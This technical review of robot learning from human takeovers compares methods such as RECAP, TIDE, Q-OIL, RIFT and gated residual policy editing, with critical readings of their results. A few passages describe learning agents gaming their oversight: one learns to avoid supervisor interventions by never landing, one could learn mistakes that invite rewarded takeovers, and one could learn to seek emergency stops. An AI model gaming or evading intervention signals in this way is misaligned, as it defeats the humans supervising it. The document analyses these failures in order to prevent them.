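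Luo and colleagues tested how much takeovers contribute more directly than Amin and colleagues did. When they removed the takeovers and increased the number of demonstrations to 200, success fell from 100 to 48 per cent at inserting the memory card and from 100 to 0 per cent at assembling a car dashboard. HG-DAgger, which used takeovers but no reward, reached 29 and 41 per cent on these tasks. On both tasks, combining takeovers with reinforcement learning worked much better than using either without the other.

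How the person takes over also matters. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that carry the task to success, especially early in training, because they make the value estimates too high. One likely reason is that the value network learns to associate the robot's poor positions with success that the person produced. It is better to make a specific correction and then let the robot continue.

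### Training during deployment

With RECAP, the developers collect a batch of attempts and then retrain, which takes about 200 GPU-hours per round on average. TIDE, a method from October 2026, updates the policy while the robot is still working. Gu, Wei and colleagues (*Training in Deployment*, 2026) first fine-tune a large pretrained model on demonstrations of one task. A separate server then trains a copy during the session and releases a new version after every five successful attempts. The robot switches to the new version at the start of a later attempt.

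TIDE has no value function. It divides the recorded actions into overlapping blocks of 50 and labels each block by whether a person or the policy produced it. It discards blocks that contain both human and policy actions, along with every unsuccessful attempt. When the robot works alone, the input label is always set to "human".

The label records where an action came from, not how good it was. But the robot always runs in human mode, so the method still depends on the person's actions being worth imitating, much as RECAP does. Unlike RECAP, it learns nothing from failed attempts.

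In one task, the robot inserted a screwdriver bit into a holder. The training session contained 41 successful attempts lasting 21.6 minutes in total. The person controlled the robot for 3.7 per cent of that time, or about 48 seconds. The program draws human and policy blocks equally often, so each second of human control carries roughly 26 times as much weight as a second of the policy's. A poor correction would gain the same extra weight. A takeover of fewer than 50 steps (1.7 seconds) can't fill a block, so the program never draws it as a human example.

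Gu and colleagues tested the final policies on four tasks, with 20 attempts per task and no takeovers. TIDE did better than the starting policy and better than a policy trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations. They also compared it with a policy that stayed fixed while people collected takeovers and was retrained only afterwards. TIDE completed as many attempts as that policy on the screwdriver task, one more on each of two towel tasks, and two more when packing a chain into a box. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and they describe the results as comparable. The advantage of TIDE is that the robot can use the improvements during the session, which takes less than an hour.

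They examined the labels only on the screwdriver task, which has two stages, picking up the bit and inserting it. In 20 attempts, TIDE completed 32 of 40 stages. It completed 26 without source labels and 27 when it learned only from the human blocks. This is modest evidence that the policy's own successful actions are useful alongside the corrections.

### How the developers check a new version

Amin and colleagues test each new policy on the task it trained for, in the same setting where they collected the data. People judge the attempts by the same criteria as before. The method has no acceptance test, so the newest policy collects the next round's data regardless of how it performs.

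With the boxes, the success rate rose after the first round but throughput fell, and throughput improved only after the second round. A rule that rejected any loss of throughput would have kept the starting policy for another round. That might have done little harm to training, because each round starts again from the pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that starting afresh helps to prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. But a factory relying on the robots between rounds would have had good reason to keep using the old policy.

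TIDE's robot adopts each new version without a separate test, so the human supervisor is the main protection against a bad update. The share of time under human control fell during the screwdriver session, but Gu and colleagues caution that this doesn't measure how well the robot works alone. An operator might also take over less because they are tired or have come to trust the robot more.

Neither paper reports repair and retention rates, and these can't be calculated from average success rates. If success rises from 80 to 90 per cent on the same test situations, the retention rate could be anything from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Luo and colleagues disturbed their robots during the task, for example by forcing a gripper open or moving the motherboard, and saw them recover. But these trials demonstrated robustness and didn't compare the policy with an earlier version.

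None of the three papers reports tests of skills outside the trained task. This matters little for HIL-SERL, because each small network learns only one task. RECAP and TIDE start from models with much broader training, which have more skills to lose. Gu and colleagues list long-term retention among the things they did not test, and Amin and colleagues don't report whether the espresso policy can still fold a shirt. Zhu and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained a robot on five tasks in sequence, which is a good reason to test for it.

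Physical Intelligence can avoid some of this problem by keeping the original model for other tasks. Its later work also suggests a way to combine the specialists' improvements. *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model trained on varied data, including attempts that the π\*0.6 policies made during their reinforcement learning. The model's input includes labels for the speed, quality and mistakes of each recorded attempt. Without further training for each task, the model performed about as well as the separate espresso, laundry and box policies, and it had higher throughput on diverse laundry and boxes. A version trained without the data from autonomous attempts did worse on all of these tasks.

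## Experiments on how far human takeovers can be trusted

RECAP labels every takeover action as positive, which makes sense if people usually act better than the policy they interrupt. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks with HIL-SERL. They used a 3D mouse to take over when they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress, and controlled it for about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps.

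### How the study scored a correction

For each task, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy and its value function, Q\*. Success earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.99, so an action that leads to success n steps later has a value of about 0.99^n. They then compared the values of the person's action and the robot's action in the same state.

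When the gripper is jammed against a can, the robot's action might leave it 60 steps from success and the person's 58. These actions have values of 0.547 and 0.558, so the person's counts as better. In the study, the person's action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two actions at random.

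Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored each takeover as a whole, by how much closer to success the robot was at the end. The robot progressed more slowly than the reference policy would have in 83 per cent of takeovers, and ended up further from success than it began in 30 per cent. Most takeovers therefore brought the robot closer to success, but imitating all of them would also teach it many actions that set it back.

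### Why the score depends on the reference

Q\* scores a single action by how well the reference policy would do after it. When a person backs the gripper away to try a different grip, that action is the first of several planned steps, but Q\* scores it as if the reference policy would choose every action after it.

The reference is also a learned estimate. People take over when the robot is in an awkward position that the reference policy may rarely have encountered in training. In the can example, an error of 3 per cent in either value could reverse the result. Random errors pull the share of better actions towards 50 per cent, so the participants may have done better than the measured share.

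One result may be a sign of larger errors. The study estimates that an action during a takeover made the remaining time to success 3.16 times as long, on average, as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. A single bad movement can usually be undone in a few steps, so tripling the remaining time seems like a lot, unless the robot is nearly finished or drops something. Q\* may give low values to actions that the reference policy wouldn't take.

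The researchers describe a case where a lower score need not mean a worse action. The actions of the robot's final policy scored at least as high under Q\* as the people's, though both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The researchers think the people and the policy often had different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A robot that imitates some corrections of each kind may learn an unhelpful mixture.

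### When people step in

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, judged by Q\*, as its actions at other times. The clearer difference was that its progress had recently stalled or reversed. Methods such as RLIF penalise the robot for what it did just before a takeover, but the mistake may have happened much earlier.

The researchers turned this finding into a simple model of when people intervene, based on the change in value over the last nine steps. It identified 61 per cent of the moments of human control in data it had not seen, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on the quality of the latest action. But only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. The best-fitting threshold was a fall in value of 0.158, which is a clear setback rather than a pause. Participants were asked to step in when progress was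 insufficient, so people with other instructions might behave differently.

### Takeovers as hints for exploration

Q-OIL, the paper's learning method, adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. In the main experiments, the bonus was 0.025 and the reward for success was 1. When the robot is 50 steps from success, the bonus is worth about as much as being four steps closer. The policy therefore learns to try the person's action when its estimated value is close to that of the best alternative, but not when it is much lower.

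A bonus like this could teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to a takeover. Suppose a good grasp leads to success in 40 steps, which has a value of 0.67. A clumsy grasp leads to a 20-step takeover and success after 60 steps, which has a value of 0.55. But the 20 bonuses add about 0.46, which raises the clumsy grasp's apparent value to 1.01.

Q-OIL avoids this by training two value functions. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of later rewards from the task critic. The clumsy grasp then keeps its value of 0.55, while each of the person's actions during the takeover gets a single bonus of 0.025.

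As the robot needs less help, takeovers make up a smaller share of its stored experience and the bonus has less influence. The method also includes a weak imitation term, so the robot still copies people to some extent.

In simulation, the success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two critics, but fell at higher bonuses when a single critic did both jobs. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. On three tasks with a real arm, supervised by one person, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort.

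The test most relevant to altering a finished policy used a two-armed robot. The researchers froze a pretrained vision-language-action model and trained a residual correction on top of it. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. With reinforcement learning and imitation but no bonus, it never completed the task. On a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 without the bonus. People also controlled the robot for a smaller share of training with Q-OIL (18 against 25 per cent on the backpack task, and 11 against 24 per cent on the coffee bean task). The backpack result appears to come from one training run per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

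Treating a teacher's corrections as hints, rather than imitating them, is most useful when the teacher is unreliable. In simulations where the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, methods that imitated them did about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers.

### OHP-RL's gate on each preference

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies a correction's influence by situation. When a person overrides the robot, the program stores the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. Training pushes the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one. A small network called the gate sets the strength of this push between 0 and 1.

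In states where someone has intervened, the gate learns to match the target

σ(Q(s, a_person) − Q(s, a_policy)),

where σ is the logistic function from the COACH example and a_policy comes from the current policy. If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the policy's is worth 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the policy has found an action worth 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. Since success is worth 1, values usually differ by less than 1 and the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. A separate training term pushes the gate towards zero in states from the robot's unassisted practice.

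The researchers tested the gate on a task where a real robot arm has to press a bell from above without tipping it over. The policy succeeded 76 per cent of the time with a fixed strength of 0.5 and every time with the gate. A version whose gate learned a constant target of 0.5 in takeover states also succeeded every time, but it took 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the first gate. The higher success rate therefore seems to come mainly from a gate that varies between situations, while comparing the two actions makes the policy faster.

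On the hardest task, moving a sandbag, the researchers also tried less precise corrections that moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent. The success rate of SiLRI, which relies more on imitating corrections, fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

Q-OIL and OHP-RL both use the robot's value estimates to decide when a correction is worth following. Those estimates are least reliable early in training, when the robot needs the most help.

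### Humanoid robots are harder to take over

An operator who takes over a humanoid robot has to control its arms, waist, head and fingers at the same time. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a system in which the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment. Before taking over, the operator tries to match the robot's pose. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the robot's hands back while they adjust.

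On two tasks, wiping writing off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, imitating these takeovers with HG-DAgger produced a worse policy than the starting one, which had learned only from demonstrations. The new policy also often hesitated.

The proposed remedy divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage, when the task moves forward again. The reward follows RECAP's but adds a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function associates the hesitant movements in that stage with failure and the later ones with recovery. The program then estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions and labels only the top 30 per cent as positive, whether they came from a person or the policy.

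Three rounds of collecting data and retraining raised success from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task. In a separate test on the whiteboard task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent. Both versions in this test looked further ahead when estimating values than the main version, which reached 80 per cent. Each version had 20 attempts, so the drop amounts to only three successes and is weak evidence for the exact position of the penalty. The poor result from imitating the takeovers is a stronger reason to be cautious about the first moments of a humanoid takeover.

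### Taking over and handing back too late

An operator who has fixed a problem may keep control longer than necessary. The recording then includes actions in situations the policy could already handle, so less of the training goes to the actual correction. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, let a program decide when to give the operator control and when to return it to the policy.

The program compares the current camera images and the policy's planned movements with those in the policy's training recordings. It hands control to the person if, on two checks in a row, the images look unfamiliar or the planned movements differ too much from those recorded in similar situations. The policy keeps planning in the background during the takeover and regains control once its plans pass two checks in a row. The thresholds are based on successful demonstrations that were kept out of training.

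Tang and Zhi tested this on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot. The policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Average success rate | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 seconds |
| Two rounds with manual switching | 68.6% | 179.9 seconds |
| Two rounds with automatic switching | 80.0% | 122.9 seconds |

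Tang and Zhi attribute the difference between manual and automatic switching to late hand-backs. But the program also chose when each takeover began, and no experiment automated only the hand-back. Manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

In a separate test with a lidded box, the program made every necessary switch in ten attempts where someone had moved the box by 5 centimetres. It interrupted none of the ten normal attempts, while two earlier switching methods interrupted 80 to 90 per cent of them.

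Taking over too late can also teach a robot to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong, because corrections that follow a mistake begin with a recovery. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displays the robot's planned path in the real workspace, so that they could step in before a mistake. Policies trained on these earlier corrections made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements. When the policy was trained to prefer the person's action to the rejected plan, early corrections raised success on all four tasks, for example from 24 to 52 per cent at cooking a carrot. With plain imitation, they raised success on two tasks, made no difference on one and lowered it on another.

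### When a takeover counts as the end of the task

Some systems stop the robot when a person intervenes, so the programmer must decide how the learning algorithm treats the unfinished attempt. If the algorithm counts the attempt as finished, the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected, which can be a far larger penalty than intended.

Suppose a resident presses the delivery robot's emergency stop 30 seconds before it reaches the door. Without the stop, its expected return would be 100 − 30 = 70. The designers set a penalty of 1 for being stopped, but if the algorithm treats the trip as over, the stop lowers the return by 71, from 70 to −1. With the same mistake, a robot that expects to be stuck at a kerb for several minutes, losing a point every second, would get a higher return by getting someone to stop it.

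Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, showed the problem in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They gave interventions zero reward and trained the agent to stay close to its existing policy, so its behaviour shouldn't have changed. But because each emergency stop counted as the end of the task, the agent learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed.

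Pronovost and colleagues correct this by treating the stop as a truncation, which ends the recording but not the task. For a stop with penalty e, the critic's target changes from −e to −e + γV(s'), where s' is the next state and V(s') is the value the agent could still have expected from there. The delivery robot would then lose only the intended 1 point. Their method, RIFT, includes this correction, but they don't report its separate effect.

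Even when interventions are accounted for correctly, an agent can learn to avoid them without completing its task. In one version of the game, a simulated supervisor intervened when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF avoided these interventions by never approaching the ground. RIFT adds a penalty for departing from the existing policy, which had already partly learned to land, and its agent landed successfully.

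This penalty also made the agent less sensitive to slow reactions by the supervisor. When the supervisor stopped the agent as soon as the criterion for stopping was met, RIFT succeeded 99 per cent of the time and RLIF 62 per cent. With a delay of 32 steps, RIFT's success rate stayed at 99 per cent, while RLIF's fell to 1 per cent. But RIFT needs a useful starting policy. When the starting policy had learned only to avoid interventions, further training didn't meaningfully improve it. All the supervisors were programs, so the results don't show how well RIFT would work with people.

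### Removing one person's corrections

Developers may also have to undo guidance after the robot has learned from it. A resident may move out and withdraw consent, or the developers may discover that someone taught the robot to fail. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) investigated how to remove one person's influence from a policy that several people had corrected in turn.

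One of their two simulations resembles the delivery robot. An agent carries an object through a wall with a low gap and a high gap. User A prefers the low gap, while users B and C prefer the high one. Each user has four sessions, and the policy trains after every session on a mix of new corrections, earlier corrections and the original demonstrations. The goal is the policy the agent would have learned if A had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna could obtain it by rerunning the whole history without A, because the users are programs.

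Deleting A's data and retraining the original policy on the rest does not remove all of A's influence, because A also affected the other users' data. After A taught the robot to use the low gap, B was correcting a robot that headed for it, and might have intervened at other moments if A had never taught the robot.

To find out how much this matters, Pathak and Krishna ran a version in which every user corrected the original policy, so nobody saw what the others had taught. They measured how differently two policies act in the same states, in units of the typical difference between reruns with new random seeds. When users took over completely in the delivery task, deleting and retraining ended 1.30 units from the goal, whether or not the users could influence one another. In the other simulation, a three-jointed arm, removing this influence reduced the error by only 26 per cent.

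The main problem was the order of training. The robot had originally learned from the sessions one after another, but retraining mixed them together, which favoured whoever came first in each round of sessions. When Pathak and Krishna instead went back to the policy saved before A's first session and repeated the remaining updates in their original order, the result was as close to the goal as random variation allowed. Repeating them in a shuffled order was significantly worse.

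The influence between users matters much more when people only nudge the robot. The executed action is then a blend,

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_person,

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose A has taught the robot to move down towards the low gap at a speed of 0.04, and B wants it to move up at 0.04. With α = 0.3, the recorded action is 0.7 × (−0.04) + 0.3 × 0.04 = −0.016. B's correction therefore still teaches the robot to move down. If A had never been there and the robot had been moving straight ahead, the same nudge would have produced +0.012.

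Deleting user A's sessions does not remove A's habit from user B's data. No method in the study reached the goal when the nudges were of moderate strength. Even when the researchers recalculated the corrections using each user's true preference, the policy's actions remained about as far from the goal as before. A had also changed which situations the other users encountered, and the log has no record of what they would have done in different situations.

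A simpler option is to stop accepting corrections from a harmful user and let the others keep correcting the robot. In the delivery task, this eventually removed the user's habit of putting the object in the wrong place. But the user's influence on the choice of gap fell only to 15 per cent of its original strength, even though everyone else preferred the other gap, because training kept reusing the old corrections. Also deleting those corrections from storage reduced it to 2 per cent.

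More drastic methods made the robot worse at its task. On the simulated arm, training the policy to fit the removed user's corrections less well lowered task success from 76 to 54 per cent. Giving each user a separate add-on network and then deleting one lowered it to 2 per cent, because the networks had come to depend on each other during training.

For complete takeovers, developers can prepare for removal by recording the order and random seeds of all updates along with the corrections. The log also contains the data of the person who wants to be removed, so Pathak and Krishna advise deleting it once the replay is finished, along with any policies saved after that person's first session. With real users, there is no rerun to compare the result with, so developers can test whether the robot still does its job but can't directly check whether it behaves as if the person had never been there.

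## An autonomous driving model repaired without changing its parameters

Developers can withdraw a correction more easily if it never enters the policy's parameters. In Recoverability Policy Editing, a method from November 2026, Guan and Li freeze a trained driving policy and adjust its planned path only in certain dangerous situations. The correction comes from an automated safety criterion, not from a coach. Engineers define a safe state, which in the main test means that the car has not hit anything or left the drivable area. A program then uses simulation to find where the policy needs help and which corrections work.

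Like the patch to the Super Mario agent, the edit applies only in some states. Here, though, neural networks learn to recognise those states, so nobody has to describe them.

### Feasible and recoverable states

The feasible set contains every state from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains the states outside it from which a different sequence of actions can bring the car safely back into the feasible set in a finite time. The edited policy is

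π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s),

where π(s) is the original policy's output, δ(s) is a residual correction and g(s) is a gate that equals 0 or 1. The gate should be 1 only in the recoverable set. Everywhere else the car does exactly what the original policy proposes.

Suppose a road has five positions, from 0 in the centre to 4 at the edge, with a ditch at 5. The car can move one position per step. The original policy steers the car from position 1 back to 0, but from position 2 or further out it lets the car drift towards the ditch. To find the feasible set, the program first gives every safe position the label 1. It then changes a position's label to 0 if the policy's next move leads to the ditch or to a position already labelled 0.

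| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another round changes nothing, so the feasible set is positions 0 and 1. A car at position 2 is still on the road, but the original policy will take it into the ditch.

An edited policy that steers inwards can return the car to the feasible set in one step from position 2, two from position 3 and three from position 4. Guan and Li score each state as β^τ, where τ is the number of steps needed to return and β is a discount factor just below 1. With β = 0.99, the scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. A state from which the car can't return scores 0. If roadworks blocked positions 2 to 4 two steps ahead, a car at position 4 would only reach position 2 by then and would crash, so its score would be 0. A car at position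 3 would narrowly miss them.

Recovery means returning to states that this particular policy can handle. In Guan and Li's small example of a motorway with a slip road and roadworks, some states on the slip road are not recoverable, although a different policy could have stayed safe there. The gate then stays closed and the original policy keeps control, even though it is heading for an unsafe state. A separate emergency system might still help, but the method doesn't include a search for one.

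### How the networks learn and when the gate opens

Real traffic has too many states to label one by one, so two networks estimate the labels. To train the first, F, the program runs the original policy in simulated driving scenarios. If a drive ends without a failure, every state in it gets the label 1. If the car crashes or leaves the drivable area, every state up to that moment gets the label 0. F's output therefore roughly estimates the chance that the original policy will stay safe.

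The second network, G, estimates the recovery score. It starts as a copy of F and learns alongside the residual network that computes δ. When F falls below 0.3 in training, the gate opens and the residual changes the planned path until the car fails or recovers. The car counts as recovered once F rises above 0.9. A recovery gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives a reward of 0. PPO, the standard algorithm that Amin and colleagues compared with RECAP, then shifts the residual towards corrections that turned out better than G predicted. A better residual makes more states recoverable, so the program keeps updating both networks.

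After training, the gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. In between, it keeps its current setting, which prevents rapid switching.

These thresholds allow the original policy to get into serious difficulty before the edit takes over. If F is taken as a probability, the original policy keeps control even when its estimated chance of staying safe is 35 per cent. The threshold for G is low enough to allow recoveries that are unlikely to work. A 20-step recovery that always succeeds scores about 0.82, so a score of 0.1 corresponds to a 20-step recovery that succeeds about one time in eight. Trying such unlikely recoveries makes sense when the original policy will probably fail anyway.

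### Three corrections at a red light

One scenario comes from nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real city traffic. The edited policy had not trained on it. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 metres per second. Another vehicle moves in from the side and stops to let the car pass, but the car keeps slowing down for the light. At 11.3 seconds the other vehicle starts moving again. The original policy brakes harder, and the two vehicles collide at 14.1 seconds.

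With the edit, the gate opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. Each time, the residual moves the planned path left and speeds up the car.

| Time | Situation | Result without this correction |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.9 s | The car is slowing and the other vehicle is close | Collision |
| 11.4–12.3 s | The other vehicle has started to move | Collision |
| 12.9–13.2 s | The other vehicle speeds up | The car passes, but 0.447 m away instead of 0.531 m |

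The car speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and gets past. With the original policy, it crashed at about 5.9 metres per second.

Guan and Li obtained the last column by removing one correction at a time and keeping the timing of the others fixed. A working gate could have reacted to the missing correction, for example by opening earlier the next time. The test therefore shows that the first two corrections mattered in this sequence, but not that the car would always have crashed without them.

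More worryingly, the residual makes a car speed up as it approaches a red light. The definition of a safe state doesn't include traffic lights, and Guan and Li don't say whether the car crossed on red. The usual nuPlan score might not reveal a red-light violation either, because *Towards learning-based planning*, the nuPlan benchmark paper (2024), lists measures for collisions, the drivable area, direction, progress, speed limit, time to collision and comfort, but none for red lights. Engineers who want the edit to respect a rule have to include that rule in the safety criterion.

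The other vehicle also follows its recorded path whatever the car does. A real driver might have stayed put on seeing the car accelerate, or might have braked. *CaRL* (2025) reports that one planner trained by imitation scored 90 out of 100 with replayed traffic but 83 when the surrounding cars reacted.

### The test on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li ran the original policy on 1,708 scenarios, many chosen for being rare or hazardous. It was unsafe in 244 and safe in the other 1,464. After the edit, the policy was safe in 117 of the previously unsafe scenarios (48.0 per cent) and remained safe in 1,451 of the others (99.1 per cent).

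For comparison, retraining all the parameters with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training data repaired 45.5 per cent of the unsafe scenarios but kept only 871 (59.5 per cent) of the safe ones safe.

| | Original | Edited | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before and still unsafe | 244 | 127 | about 133 |
| Safe before and now unsafe | 0 | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | about 726 |

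The two repair rates are almost the same, but retraining nearly tripled the number of unsafe scenarios and the edit reduced it by 43 per cent. (The 48 per cent reduction given in the abstract leaves out the 13 regressions.) In the scenarios where the original policy was safe, the edit changed the average scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance by less than half a point. Retraining improved efficiency but clearly lowered comfort and compliance.

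Retraining doesn't have to do this much damage. The training data contained only scenarios in which the original policy was unsafe, so it included no examples of what the policy already did well. Guan and Li mention methods that limit such forgetting but didn't include one in the comparison.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) also used an automated safety controller, but trained its overrides into the policy's parameters. The method was tested on Mountain Car, with an added rule that the car must not reach the top too fast. The original policy broke this rule and took 83.8 steps on average. Training on the overrides made the policy safe but slower, at 89.3 steps. When the training also kept the new policy as close as possible to the original, the policy was safe and took 84.9 steps, so limiting the change avoided most of the slowdown. Mountain Car has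 only two state variables, so this is only weak evidence about a large driving network.

At the same repair and retention rates, the edit would create more unsafe scenarios than it removed if the original policy were unsafe less than about 1.8 per cent of the time. The gate would probably open less often in everyday traffic, which should reduce regressions, but the test doesn't show by how much.

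### What the safety proof assumes

Guan and Li prove that a car starting in the feasible set will never crash, provided that every disturbance leaves it in either the feasible or the recoverable set. If a disturbance moves the car into the recoverable set, the gate opens at once, the residual brings the car back to the feasible set, and the original policy takes over again. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the gate identifies both sets exactly, and that the residual is the best possible one.

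The tested system has only learned estimates. Training drives end after a limited time, so a state can get the label 1 even if the policy would have crashed shortly afterwards. The network also can't see another driver's intentions. In the red-light scenario, F was close to 1 early on, although the original policy was heading for a collision.

The gate opened in 5.81 per cent of the scenarios that the original policy completes safely, or about 85, whereas an exact gate would have stayed closed in all of them. If the simulation repeats exactly, all 13 regressions must be among these 85, because the car drives just as before when the gate stays closed. About 15 per cent of the unnecessary interventions would then have ended in failure.

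The gate stayed closed in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. Some of these may have been unrecoverable, in which case even an exact gate would have stayed closed. The gate opened in the other 202 or so, and the edit repaired 117 of them. Guan and Li don't separate the remaining failures into those that no correction could have prevented and those caused by the estimates or the residual.

So the proof applies to an ideal version of the method, and these tests ran the real version only in simulation, not in a car. The results also don't include a rule for deciding whether 13 regressions are acceptable.

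### Learning the residual from takeovers

A person can also decide when a frozen policy needs correcting. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to help a simulation-trained robot arm assemble furniture. An operator took over when the arm made a mistake. The researchers trained a residual network on the corrections and a gate on when people had intervened. They found that two methods that trained the policy itself on takeovers tended to erase what it had already learned.

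The newer *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. The robot executes the frozen policy's action plus a scaled residual. When a person steps in, their input replaces the learned residual, so they adjust the policy's movement instead of performing the whole movement themselves. The person also marks each attempt as a success or failure and can stop the robot.

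The starting policies succeeded 50 to 80 per cent of the time on three tasks with an aviation plug: placing it on a target, standing it upright and inserting it into a socket. After 40 to 90 minutes of training, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. During an hour of training on the insertion task, the robot made 15 emergency stops when training without a person's help and 2 when a person helped.

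Some of the improvement came from a force sensor rather than from the person. The gripper hides part of the socket from the cameras, and the residual network succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the sensor, compared with 50 per cent without it. A practical advantage of adding a separate network is that it can use a sensor the frozen policy never had.

In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), the person takes full control, and the program computes the residual afterwards. If the frozen policy wants to move the gripper 4 millimetres to the right and the person moves it 1 millimetre to the left, the target for the residual is 5 millimetres to the left. Training combines the reward for completing the task, a term that makes the residual imitate these targets, and a small penalty for the three actions before a takeover.

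The penalty is 0.05 for the last action before the person steps in, then 0.03 and 0.018 for the two before that. The reward for success is 10. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that a robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its other actions, so a small penalty is sensible.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a real arm. They trained three times on each task and tested on 50 starting positions. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Basic residual" includes takeovers but not the imitation term, the penalty or the zero-correction start.

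| Task | Frozen policy (20 demonstrations) | Imitation (100 demonstrations) | HIL-SERL | Basic residual | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36 | 84 | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28 | 60 | 94 | 12 | 96 |
| Inserting a vent lid | 44 | 80 | 84 | 12 | 100 |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

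Res-HIL did best or equal best on every task. HIL-SERL, which trains the complete policy, did not learn the longer cable tasks in the 45 minutes available. On the vent task, it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. It would have scored 100 per cent if the researchers had counted these attempts as successes.

The basic residual did worse than the frozen policy it was correcting on all five tasks. A residual method that trained without takeovers also ended at 4 per cent success on the easy peg task and zero on the rest, despite starting with 100 demonstrations. Freezing the parameters preserves the policy's output, but a bad residual can still make every action worse. On the easy peg task, leaving out only the imitation term lowered success from 100 to 20 per cent, while leaving out only the penalty lowered it to 92 per cent within 30 minutes.

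### A gate that learns from the moments before a takeover

Neither of these two systems has a gate, so the residual acts throughout the task. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate like Guan and Li's with human corrections. An operator adds small adjustments during eight to ten attempts at each task, and the gate learns to recognise the five states just before each adjustment begins.

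States during the adjustment are less useful for this, because the person has already changed the robot's position. A gate trained on those states never opened in ten unaided attempts, while one trained on the earlier states opened in all ten.

The operator's corrections also determine the directions in which the residual may move the arm, and reinforcement learning chooses the correction within those limits. Across three tasks, successes rose from 12 to 27 of 36 attempts. A residual that only copied the operator succeeded in 11 of 36, and on the tray-stacking task it lowered the frozen policy's successes from 7 to 3 of 12.

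This seems to conflict with Res-HIL, where imitating the corrections was essential, but Res-HIL combines imitation with a reward, so it can depart from a poor correction. Singh and colleagues also use the corrections to guide learning, though differently. Both results suggest that a person's corrections help find a good residual, even if the best residual doesn't copy them.

The gate still misses many of the moments when a person would step in. In recordings of inserting a marker into a groove that were kept out of training, it detected 17 of 36 such moments. It may also reflect the habits of the one operator who supplied the corrections.

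The size of a residual affects how many of the frozen policy's successes it turns into failures. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, trained a residual on 112 simulated tasks, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning but no takeovers, and tested it on 18 others. Success rose from 23.3 per cent to between 50.0 and 57.6 per cent, depending on the version. But 4.9 to 10.2 per cent of all attempts changed from success to failure, so only 56 to 79 per cent of the frozen policy's successes were kept. Running the frozen policy again without the residual kept about 91 per cent. Halving the correction reduced the losses in all three versions and also raised overall success.

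Training the residual on few tasks was much riskier. A residual trained on only two tasks succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time on those two and 1.0 per cent of the time on the other 18. A gate that stays closed on unfamiliar tasks might have prevented much of this loss.

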